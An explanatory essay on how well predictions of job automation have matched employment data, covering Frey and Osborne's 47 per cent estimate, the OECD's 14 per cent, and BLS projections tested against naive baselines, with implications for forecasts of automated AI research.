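# How Well Occupational Automation Predictions Have Held Up, and What They Imply for AI Research

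## Tasks, occupations and what counts as a correct prediction

Predictions about which jobs machines will take over are about as old as the computer. In the 1950s and 1960s some observers expected computers and factory automation to eliminate jobs on a massive scale. The US Congress held hearings, and a presidential commission produced a report in several volumes. Concern faded as economic growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent. According to Michael Handel's 2022 review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), it returned in the late 1980s, when economists noticed pay gaps widening between more and less educated workers, and again after 2010, as machines got much better at recognising images, handling speech and driving. The best-known estimate from that last wave, published by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University in 2013, was that 47 per cent of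 US jobs were at risk.

Many of these forecasts have reached or nearly reached their target dates, so we can now check how accurate they were. The results also bear on newer forecasts of when AI will take over the research and engineering that produce better AI, which some people who study AI expect within a few years. These forecasts often rely on the same reasoning as the older ones, inferring what will happen to a job from what machines can newly do and what the job consists of. If that reasoning has tended to fail, knowing which step failed would help us judge the newer forecasts.

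### What a job consists of

In official statistics, an occupation is a category of jobs, such as "tellers" or "lawyers". A task is one identifiable piece of the work in an occupation. The standard US source for both is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It has 1,016 occupational titles, detailed data on 923 of them, and more than 19,000 task statements.

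The O*NET entry for bank tellers lists 28 tasks. Several involve handling money, such as counting notes and coins, cashing a cheque after checking the signature and the balance, and reconciling the drawer at the end of a shift. Some are calculations, such as working out fees and interest. Others involve customers, such as sorting out a discrepancy in an account and explaining or selling savings products. A cash machine can pay out money and ordinary software can compute interest, but neither is much use to a customer who disputes a charge. In the survey behind the entry, 96 per cent of respondents reported constant contact with other people. Whether a machine can do a teller's job is therefore a separate question for each task, and the answers may differ.

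An official title can also cover quite different jobs. Some estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks counted all three million jobs in the broad category of truck drivers and driver/sales workers. Handel pointed out that only 1.7 million of these were heavy-truck drivers, and that some of those, such as cement-truck drivers, do not work the long motorway routes that suit autonomous vehicles best.

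Researchers often summarise an occupation's task list as an exposure score, which measures how far a technology could do or speed up those tasks. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues devised a scale for language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A task scores 1 if the model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four equally weighted tasks scored 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 has an average score of 0.625. This does not mean that 62.5 per cent of the jobs will go. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) treat exposure as potential change to work tasks, and expect only some of that change to end in job loss.

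### Capability, adoption and employment

Someone who predicts that machines will take over a job may be making any of three claims. The capability claim is that a machine can do the task. The adoption claim is that employers will use the machine for it. The employment claim is that fewer people will work in the occupation as a result. Public discussion tends to go directly from capability to employment, although each claim can be true while the next is false.

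People may not use AI for a task even when it appears capable of doing it. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared exposure scores with records of what people used Claude for. Authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies has the top score of 1, which looked right to them, yet they had never observed Claude doing this task. Legal constraints, the need for particular software and the need for a person to check the result can all limit adoption. Across computer and mathematical occupations, the capability measure was 94 per cent and observed use was 33 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the method, since Massenkoff and McCrory gave only half weight to uses in which Claude assisted a person and could not see what people did with rival models. The two measures also differ in what they cover, because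 a tool that doubles the speed of a task may still leave half the work to a person.

Employment also often does not fall when a technology is adopted. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, and housekeepers spend a meaningful share of their time vacuuming. Yet the number of maids and housekeepers in the United States fell by only 0.3 per cent between 2008 and 2018. This example is imperfect, since many buyers presumably had no housekeeper. The legal profession is a better one. Software can search large sets of documents for a lawsuit, and in the 2010s this led to predictions of trouble for lawyers. But Dana Remus and Frank Levy, whose work Handel cites, found that document review took up only about 4 per cent of lawyers' billed hours. The number of lawyers grew by 8.5 per cent from 2008 to 2018.

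A little arithmetic shows why. If a machine removes a share *s* of the hours that a unit of output requires, and customers buy a share *g* more of the output, then the hours of human work change by a factor of

$$(1 - s)(1 + g).$$

If *s* is 4 per cent, demand has to grow by about 4.2 per cent to cancel the loss, and population growth may supply that even if prices do not fall. If *s* is 50 per cent, demand has to double. Much of the disagreement about automation and jobs is about how large *s* and the growth in demand are likely to be. Employers can also reduce or delay the effect on employment by giving the freed hours to other work or by letting staff numbers shrink slowly as people retire.

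The employment claim may be false for a whole workforce but true for part of it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026, a period in which use of generative AI became widespread. They found no evidence of economy-wide job displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

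Employment can also fall for reasons that have little to do with machines doing the work. The number of US telemarketers dropped by 51 per cent between 2008 and 2018, and BLS researchers attributed most of the drop to "do not call" registers and caller ID. A 2008 prediction that software would replace telemarketers would have seemed correct but been mostly wrong about the cause. "Displacement" here therefore means only a fall in employment caused by machines doing the work.

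### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be judged on four things: its direction, its ranking, its size and timing, and whether it beats a naive baseline. It can do well on one and badly on another.

The easiest thing to predict correctly is the direction of change, meaning whether an occupation will grow or shrink. Most occupations grow in most decades, so a good score on direction can mean very little. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the bureau correctly projected the direction of change for 86 per cent of occupational groups over 2014–24. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so predicting growth for every major group would have scored 82 per cent.

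Ranking is about order: did the occupations that the forecaster placed at the bottom really do worse than the ones at the top? The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. List the *n* occupations by forecast growth and again by actual growth, take the difference *d* between each occupation's two positions, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

The rank correlation between projected and actual growth is 1 when the two orders match exactly, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, calculated it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth projections for 338 occupations from 1988 to 2000. They got 0.43, which is clearly better than chance but still leaves many occupations far from their predicted places. Six of the 20 occupations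 that the bureau expected to grow fastest were among the 20 that did.

The size and timing of changes in employment are harder to predict than their direction. BLS expected the number of labourers who move freight and stock to shrink by 0.8 per cent between 2008 and 2018, but it grew by 27.5 per cent, possibly because of online shopping. For bank tellers, BLS got the direction right but the timing wrong. *Tellers*, a page in its career handbook, shows 432,500 jobs in 2020 and a projection of 359,400 for 2030. The O*NET figure for 2024 is 347,400, so the fall projected over ten years took at most four. Stekler and Thomas warn that judging a forecast by a single end-year can mislead, because a recession in that year would make a sound long-run forecast look bad. A forecast also needs a date, because without one it can never be shown to be wrong.

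The last check is against a naive baseline, a simple forecast that a better method should beat. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* defines a naive model as any model that is simple to estimate and needs no sophisticated system. One version assumes that every occupation keeps its present share of total employment. Another, which Stekler and Thomas used, assumes that each occupation will keep growing or shrinking as it did over the previous period. Employment in many occupations moves in the same direction for decades, so a forecaster who studies automation and predicts that typists will decline may only have rediscovered the trend.

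An invented example puts these together. Suppose that a forecaster in 2015 predicted ten-year changes in three occupations, each with 100,000 workers.

| Occupation | Forecast change | Actual change | Change in the previous decade | Forecast's error | Error from assuming the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | −60% | −10% | −8% | 50 points | 2 points |
| Drivers | −30% | −2% | +3% | 28 points | 5 points |
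| Carers | −5% | +15% | +12% | 20 points | 3 points |

The forecaster ranked the three occupations correctly, so the rank correlation is 1, though a random ordering of three would achieve this one time in six. The forecast got the direction right for clerks and drivers and wrong for carers. It was far off on size, with an average error of about 33 percentage points. It implied a loss of 95,000 jobs out of 300,000, but employment rose by 3,000. A forecast that repeated the previous decade's changes would have produced the same ranking, also two correct directions out of three, and an average error of about 3 points.

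The forecaster might reply that the predicted fall in clerical jobs will still happen, only later. At 10 per cent a decade, a 60 per cent fall takes about 87 years. How much this matters depends on what the forecast is used for. The ranking would have been enough for a school-leaver choosing between clerical work and care work, but a government that had set aside money to retrain 95,000 people would have wanted to know the size of the fall.

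### Automating AI research and engineering

AI research and engineering is the work of producing better AI systems through experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and putting together data. They run the experiments, which for large ones means spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures. Then they analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas.

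The government's task list is too coarse to be much help for AI R&D. The nearest official occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks, and the first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), staff at the research organisation Epoch AI proposed a replacement with more than sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. They rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 means AI is not used, 2 means it assists, 3 means it does large chunks under close direction, 4 means it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves, and 5 means it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. The staff acknowledge that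 the ratings are their own judgement.

Automation is partial unless every task reaches level 5, which is a far stronger condition than a high average. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) separate the execution of the work from its review and from decision-making, meaning the choice of research direction and the approval of costly or risky steps. They count the process as complete only when AI systems develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. Decision-making has shifted to AI the least. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and engineering work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. That is a very fast rise in partial automation, but people still set the direction and sign off. Pistillo and colleagues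 also require that AI systems have the authority to act as well as the capability, so the difference between capability and adoption applies inside AI companies too. A forecast that "AI research will be automated by 2028" could come true at level 4 and fail at level 5, so nobody can score it without knowing which level the forecaster meant.

Automating AI research has higher stakes than automating most occupations because better AI systems could speed up the research that leads to still better ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Based on preliminary evidence, they think this is possible, and they name four things that could slow it: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data,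 tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs.

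## Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent and the employment record that followed

The best-known modern forecast is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of computerisation. Telemarketers got 0.99 and oral surgeons got 0.004. It is one of the easiest forecasts to check, because the US government still counts the people in nearly all of these occupations and anyone can look up whether those with high scores have shrunk. How to interpret a fall or a rise depends on what the probabilities mean, which depends on how Frey and Osborne produced them.

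### Where the number came from

In the standard economic account, computers replaced people in routine tasks, which follow rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had extended automation beyond these tasks, because a program given enough examples can learn to recognise patterns that nobody could put into rules. They argued that almost any task was already open to automation unless it ran into one of three "engineering bottlenecks". Robots were bad at perceiving and handling irregular objects in cluttered places. Computers could generate novelty, but nobody knew how to specify which novelties people would value. Computers also could not read and respond to human emotion in real time. Frey and Osborne expected the bottlenecks to last for another decade or two, though they noted that firms can sometimes redesign the work to avoid one. For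 example, Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could navigate.

The estimate started from human judgement. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, to pick the 70 occupations they felt surest about and label each one by hand. They read each occupation's task list and job description in O*NET and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, assuming that enough data were available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task in it, and a 0 otherwise. Coelli and Borland (2019) re-examined the exercise in *Behind the headline number* and printed the list. Thirty-seven occupations got a 1, among them cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, loan officers and accountants. The 33 that got a 0 included surgeons,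 judges, plumbers, waiters and housekeepers.

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne used nine O*NET ratings as proxies for the bottlenecks. For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped or awkward positions. For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts. For social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. O*NET gives examples for most of these ratings. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is in the middle and open-heart surgery is high.

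They then fitted a model that predicts an occupation's label from its nine ratings, *x*. The model computes a score *f*(*x*), which can be any positive or negative number, and converts it into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}.$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. In the simplest version, *f* is a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne preferred a Gaussian process, a method that does not fix the shape of *f* in advance and assumes only that occupations with similar ratings get similar scores. To compare the two, they fitted each to a random half of the 70 occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Their main measure was the chance that an occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than one labelled 0, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect model. The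 Gaussian process reached 0.894 and the weighted sum 0.827.

Frey and Osborne called their model accurate, and it did reproduce their own labels accurately. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports error rates implying that the model agreed with 30 of the 37 occupations labelled automatable and 31 of the 33 labelled not automatable. If the workshop had been consistently wrong about some kind of work, the model would have learned the mistake and scored just as well.

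Finally, Frey and Osborne added up the jobs in the 702 occupations, which employed 138 million workers in 2010. They classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was 0.7 or more, and as low risk if it was below 0.3. High-risk occupations held 47 per cent of employment, medium-risk ones 19 per cent and low-risk ones 33 per cent. Every job in a high-risk occupation counted towards the 47 per cent, whether the occupation scored 0.71 or 0.99. Housekeepers, whom the workshop had labelled 0, scored 0.69 in the model. A score of 0.70 would have added close to 900,000 jobs to the high-risk group.

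Coelli and Borland repeated the calculation with other cut-offs. Their figure at the 0.7 cut-off is 48 per cent instead of 47 because they counted only employees, not the self-employed.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US employees in high-risk occupations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

Nothing in the method favours a cutoff of 0.7 over 0.9 or 0.6, so the same model and labels could have produced a headline figure of a third or three-fifths.

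### The disclaimer and the headline

In their limitations section, Frey and Osborne wrote: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." By their account, the 47 per cent was the share of employment that machines could potentially replace over an unspecified number of years, judged by technical capability alone. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, as well as what happens when a machine takes over some of a person's tasks and the person does more of the others. Elsewhere they said they were not forecasting the future mix of occupations.

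Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne went further and expected that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two". They suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", in which occupations with high scores are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Their method does not support a timeline, because it contains no dates. Workshop participants judged what the equipment of 2013 could do, and a score of 0.9 means that an occupation's nine ratings resemble those of occupations labelled 1.

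Frey and Osborne also noticed that the scores bunched near 0 and 1, and took this as a sign of two waves of automation with a "technological plateau" between them. Coelli and Borland attribute the bunching to the model, since a model of this type tends to produce predictions near 0 and 1 when it is fitted to labels split almost evenly between ones and zeros.

Readers mostly repeated the number and the timescale without the qualifications. Walsh describes the result as 47 per cent of employment "under risk of automation in the next two decades", which is a fair summary of the stronger passages. In his review for BLS, Michael Handel treats it as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by 47 per cent over 20 years, which Frey and Osborne never said. Other researchers applied the scores to Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Africa, and the World Bank used them for 40 developing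 countries. By August 2019, the paper had more than 4,100 citations on Google Scholar.

Employment data can easily refute the popular reading, but not an undated claim about capability alone. Coelli and Borland proposed a test of an intermediate claim. If technology affects employment and the scores correctly describe each occupation's exposure, high-scoring occupations should do worse than low-scoring ones, even if employment grows in all of them.

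### Why the OECD arrived at 14 per cent

In 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a much lower estimate. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, started from the same expert assessment and bottlenecks, and estimated that about 14 per cent of jobs across 32 countries had a probability of automation above 0.7. That is more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

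The main difference is that Frey and Osborne scored each occupation and applied the score to everyone in it, while Nedelkoska and Quintini scored individual jobs, using the Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report what they do. Suppose an occupation has 100 clerks with an average automation probability of 0.75. Scoring the occupation adds all 100 jobs to the high-risk total. But perhaps 40 of the clerks mostly enter data and have a probability of 0.9, while the other 60 also deal with complaints and have a probability of 0.65. Scoring each job then adds only 40 jobs to the total, even though the average is still 0.75.

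This cannot be the whole explanation, because some workers in an occupation that averages 0.6 will score above 0.7 and be added to the total. For the total to fall as far as it did, the scores must also have moved towards the middle, which coarse data can cause. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, using the same survey a little earlier, estimated that 9 per cent of US jobs were at risk. Coelli and Borland concluded that differences between workers with the same job title did not seem to explain the gap between 9 and 47 per cent. The survey data sorted people into only 39 broad occupational groups and covered a limited set of tasks, so occupations with very different risks were blurred together. Nedelkoska and Quintini used finer categories and got a somewhat higher figure, as one would expect if blurring had lowered the earlier one, although the two estimates cover different sets of countries.

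Some of the drop seems to come from looking at tasks. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) cites a German estimate by Dengler and Matthes, who worked from the tasks typical of each occupation and put 15 per cent of workers in high-risk jobs. Still, the 14 per cent estimate is better read as the answer to a differently posed question than as a correction of the 47 per cent.

It also inherits the weaknesses of the 70 labels. Accountants got a 1, meaning that machines could do every part of the job, but Coelli and Borland point out that accountants' O*NET tasks include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to financial controls. They also object that labellers were told to assume that data were available, since collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Of the 13 non-routine office and professional occupations that got a 1, 12 have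 average or above-average ratings for "getting information". Frey and Osborne did not explain how they combined the views of the labellers, who were technologists and may have been inclined to expect a lot from technology. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) later wrote that there was "little good evidence" on which activities machine learning could automate, and collected more than 4,500 ratings of individual tasks from over 150 experts.

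Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as a bottleneck to automation, but the average manual dexterity rating was higher in their high-risk group (36) than in their low-risk group (22). Coelli and Borland suggest that this happened because manual jobs tend to need less originality and persuasion, and the model's predictions depended mostly on those.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Coelli and Borland ran the most direct test. They compared the scores of 701 of the 702 occupations with their employment growth from 2013 to 2018, giving large occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the rest. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

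Using the full range of scores gives a clearer result. The model predicts growth of 13 per cent for an occupation with an automation probability of 0 and 6.4 per cent for one with a probability of 1, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in growth between occupations. Some predictions missed by a wide margin. The number of personal care aides, an occupation in the high-risk group, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

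Coelli and Borland then tested whether the scores added any information to an older, simpler classification, which economists had used since 2003 to sort occupations by whether the work is routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive. Routine cognitive occupations, mainly office and sales jobs, grew by about 1 per cent over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for these four groups, the gap between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1 shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7, which could easily be chance. The two classifications overlap heavily, with Frey and Osborne's high-risk group taking in 81 per cent of routine cognitive employment and only 12 per cent of non-routine cognitive employment. Frey and Osborne had claimed that existing frameworks could not deal with technology that reached beyond routine tasks, but any accuracy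 their scores had over these five years came mostly from identifying routine work.

The routine classification also predicted poorly, explaining only about 8 per cent of the variation. The test covered only five years, all of them years of steady economic growth, though starting from 2010 made little difference to the results. One other finding partly supports Frey and Osborne's theory but counts against the model they built on it. Occupations in the bottom third for perception and manipulation grew by about 6 points less than those in the middle third, as expected if dexterity protects a job, but the top third did no better than the middle.

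The international evidence is similar. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, an OECD working paper, followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk jobs, or about 0.8 and 2.4 per cent a year. The gap is bigger than in the US data, but if the two groups had started out equal in size, the high-risk group's share of their combined employment would have fallen only from 50 to 47 per cent. Employment rose in every country. The OECD's policy brief on the study adds that countries with higher automation risk in 2012 later had faster employment growth, the opposite of what we would expect if national risk figures were forecasts of job losses.

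Georgieff and Milanez also looked at workers with little education, who were expected to suffer most. These workers already held a disproportionate number of the high-risk jobs in 2012, and their concentration in those jobs increased afterwards. Their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups, largely because the number of such workers fell in line with demand for them. This kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from other differences between high-risk and low-risk jobs, such as exposure to offshoring or to a shift in spending towards health and education.

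Handel's study for BLS collected the occupations given as examples in four widely cited works on automation and did not use the scores. Ten were close to pure cases, which robots and AI could plausibly affect but earlier office software had not. They included truck drivers, cleaners, fast-food workers and financial advisers. Employment in these ten grew by 13.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, against 6.6 per cent for all jobs. Older computing had also affected another 17 occupations, such as cashiers, loan officers and telemarketers, where employment grew by 2.7 per cent.

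The 13.9 per cent increase came mostly from fast-food workers and freight labourers, who accounted for 86 per cent of it. Together, the other eight occupations grew by 3.4 per cent, about half the national rate. Among those eight, only surgeons declined steeply, by 30 per cent, and their number had been falling before the AI advances of the 2010s. So there was no mass displacement in the occupations that writers on automation had chosen as their best examples, but most of those occupations were not doing well either.

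Handel also calculated how unusual the job losses implied by the popular reading of the 47 per cent would be. An occupation that shrinks by a quarter in each of two decades loses 44 per cent of its jobs. Between 1999 and 2018, 81 of 669 occupations lost more than 45 per cent. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 per cent of all jobs in 1999, while total employment grew by 17 per cent. Many of the biggest declines, including those among typists, switchboard operators and data-entry clerks, were caused by old technology.

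*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the most recent test and extends into the period of generative AI. It compared Frey and Osborne's scores with US employment from 2019 to 2024. High-risk occupations shrank by 3 per cent on average, moderate-risk ones shrank by 6 per cent and low-risk ones grew by 8 per cent. This appears to be the best result so far for the forecast, since the high-risk group finally lost jobs.

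Broady and colleagues used only 70 occupations, though, and a different 70 from those the workshop had labelled. Their occupations came from a Microsoft study of the company's Copilot assistant. The study listed the 40 occupations where AI was most applicable and the 40 where it was least applicable, so the sample leaves out those in the middle, including cashiers, heavy-truck drivers and accountants. The averages are also unweighted, so dredge operators count as much as roofers. The medians below come from the paper's list of occupations.

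| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change, 2019–24 | Median change | Number that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 |

Employment of models, one of the high-risk occupations, grew by 131 per cent. Without models, the high-risk average would be about −6 per cent, the same as the moderate group's. Prosthodontists, a small dental speciality, grew by 55 per cent and raised the low-risk average considerably, while the typical low-risk occupation barely changed. The period also includes the pandemic, and hotel porters, dishwashers and passenger attendants, all in the high-risk group, had reasons to lose jobs that were unrelated to computers. Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused the changes. Their figures are consistent with a modest disadvantage for occupations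 with a score above 0.3, but are too noisy to show whether a score of 0.9 was worse than a score of 0.5.

All of these tests compare scores with employment without checking whether machines took over the high-scoring jobs. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, took 1,505 expert reports on how automated each of 832 US job types was between 1999 and 2019, and checked what predicted the level of automation. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to future automation explained about 15 per cent of the variation. Twenty-five ordinary O*NET features explained about 55 per cent, and the vulnerability measures added little to them. The strongest single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the job, which is more typical of assembly lines than of machine learning. The features that predicted automation did not change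 over the 20 years.

Picking the best 25 of 251 features somewhat favors the features in this comparison. The result still suggests why forecasts like Frey and Osborne's contain some information. The jobs that experts rate as vulnerable to future automation seem to be largely ones that machines have already been changing for decades.

Scholl and Hanson also found that jobs that became more automated did not, on average, see any change in pay or employment. If that is right, even a perfect forecast of which jobs machines would enter would have poorly predicted which jobs would shrink. Hanson acknowledged a serious caveat in *Automation* (2019). The experts' standards may have drifted, so that what they called highly automated in 1999 seemed ordinary by 2019. If so, the data could hide a large increase in automation. In a note added in May 2025 to *No Recent Automation Revolution* (2020), Hanson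 reported that five more years of data had changed little.

### The ranking, the scale and the time left

Frey and Osborne's ranking did better than chance. In the United States and across 21 OECD countries, occupations that their method marked as risky tended to grow more slowly. But the ranking did not clearly improve on what economists already knew. A school-leaver deciding in 2013 whether to become a data-entry clerk would have got the right answer from the 2003 classification too, or from comparing the number of data-entry clerks with the number ten years earlier.

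The size of the employment changes does not fit a straight-line decline to zero over 20 years. On that path, high-risk occupations would have lost a quarter of their 2013 employment by 2018, but they had gained about 7 per cent. The 6 per cent growth across the OECD countries and the 3 per cent fall in the small Chicago sample are also far from that path.

Frey and Osborne's defenders can reasonably reply that the forecast period may not be over. A decade or two from 2013 ends somewhere between 2023 and 2033, and the forecast did not specify a steady decline in jobs. New technology often spreads slowly at first. Handel, a critic of the forecast, provides some of the best evidence for this. Employment of word processors and typists fell 80 per cent between 1999 and 2018, a delayed effect of the microcomputers that began to arrive in the early 1980s. Someone who checked a 1983 forecast of the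 end of typing jobs after five years might well have judged it wrong.

The reply defends the weak version of the forecast better than the strong one. If a new technology takes 35 years to have its full effect, "relatively soon" was a mistake even if the list of occupations was good. Time is also running short for large losses. For high-risk employment to fall to half its 2013 level by 2033, it would have had to shrink by about 5 per cent a year from 2018, or 40 per cent in a decade. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations that shrank by at least 30 per cent a decade held only about 7 per cent of jobs.

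Generative AI could still bring losses on that scale. If it does, the forecast should be judged by which occupations lose the most jobs as well as by the total, because AI has since made fast progress on the creative and social tasks that Frey and Osborne expected to resist automation longest. They gave writers a 0.038 probability of automation, editors 0.055 and roofers 0.90. If employment of writers and editors collapses by 2033 while roofing employment holds steady, automation will have arrived within their decade or two, but in occupations they scored as low-risk.

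## Official job projections and the test against simple trends

Frey and Osborne's scores need to be compared with forecasts made without any special theory about machines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published such forecasts for decades. Each round projects employment in several hundred occupations, covering the whole economy, for a target year, and BLS later publishes an evaluation of the projections' accuracy. The projections are a good benchmark for automation forecasts because they show what a well-staffed agency can achieve with the best employment data available and no particular stake in the outcome.

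### How BLS makes a projection

*Employment Projections*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, describes six steps that lead from the whole economy down to occupations. Staff project the size of the labour force and then the growth of the economy. They divide that growth among the goods and services that people, firms and governments buy, and use tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how much each industry must produce. They then convert each industry's output into jobs and split those jobs among occupations, using a table of each occupation's share of employment in each industry. In 2019, for example, flight attendants made up 25.8 per cent of airline employment and pilots 16.1 per cent.

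*How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) gives a simplified example in which manufacturing and services each employ half of all workers. Half of manufacturing workers are in production jobs and no service workers are, so production workers make up 25 per cent of the workforce. If manufacturing shrinks to 20 per cent of employment and its staffing pattern stays the same, production workers fall to 10 per cent, even though no factory has automated anything. If factories also cut the production share of their own staff from 50 to 40 per cent, the figure falls to 8 per cent. The shift between industries accounts for 15 of the 17 percentage points of decline.

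Technology enters the calculation in two places. The equation that turns an industry's output into hours of work includes a time trend for the usual rise in output per worker. Analysts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics then adjust the staffing patterns by hand, after reading articles, interviewing experts and looking at past data. The Bureau sorts the reasons for these adjustments into five kinds: changes in what an industry produces, who employs the workers, how productive they are, which occupation does a task, and whether people or equipment do it. Only the last is automation in the strict sense. For the 2002–12 round, the Bureau gave its analysts standard sizes to choose from: 10 per cent for a small change, 20 for a moderate one and 35 for a large one.

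BLS insists on calling its results projections, not forecasts. It assumes full employment in the target year and does not try to predict recessions. People use the numbers as forecasts anyway, since BLS publishes them mainly in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a guide for people choosing careers.

### The scorecards

The most visible errors in Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections are in the total number of jobs. BLS projected average occupational growth of 6.5 per cent for 2014–24, but the actual figure was 12.9 per cent. For 2008–18 it projected 10.1 per cent, and actual growth was 6.7 per cent. BLS attributes the 2008–18 error to the unusually long recovery from the recession during which it made the projections. Errors like these come mostly from the business cycle and are weak evidence of how well BLS predicted which occupations would grow or decline.

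The more informative test therefore uses each occupation's share of all jobs. If *p* is an occupation's projected share in the target year and *a* its actual share, both in per cent, the total error is

$$E = \sum_i |p_i - a_i|.$$

Half of *E* is the percentage of jobs that the projection put in the wrong occupation. BLS compares its *E* with that of a naive baseline that holds each occupation's share of employment constant. For 2014–24, *E* was 19.6 for BLS and 21.1 for the baseline, so BLS put about 98 of every 1,000 jobs in the wrong occupation, compared with about 106 for the baseline.

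Because the baseline assumes no change, its error equals the whole change in the mix of jobs over the decade. BLS's projections removed only about 7 per cent of that error. The shifts that the analysts predicted correctly only slightly outweighed those they missed, underestimated or wrongly predicted. The result looks better when counted by occupation, but BLS was still closer on only 58 per cent of them (475, against 345 for the baseline). The projections meet BLS's own standard, which is that the elaborate method should be more accurate on a majority of variables.

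The two earlier scorecards are much the same.

| | 2008–18 | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth, projected | 10.1% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Average growth, actual | 6.7% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Total share error, BLS | 14.7 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Total share error, naive baseline | 15.8 | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| Error removed by BLS | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| Occupations on which BLS was closer | 413 of 737 | 432 of 748 | 475 of 820 |

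The three periods overlap, so they are not independent tests. BLS also changed how it handles occupations whose official definitions had shifted, which makes small differences between the columns hard to interpret. But the advantage is nearly the same size in each period.

BLS correctly predicted whether employment would grow or shrink 86 per cent of the time for 2014–24, only four points better than predicting growth everywhere. The figure for 2008–18 was 78 per cent, but that evaluation counted individual occupations, so the higher figure for 2014–24 does not in itself show improvement. Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the economy as a whole is harder. BLS was right 52 per cent of the time for 2008–18, about the same as a coin toss. For 2012–22 it reports 67 per cent, counted over occupational groups.

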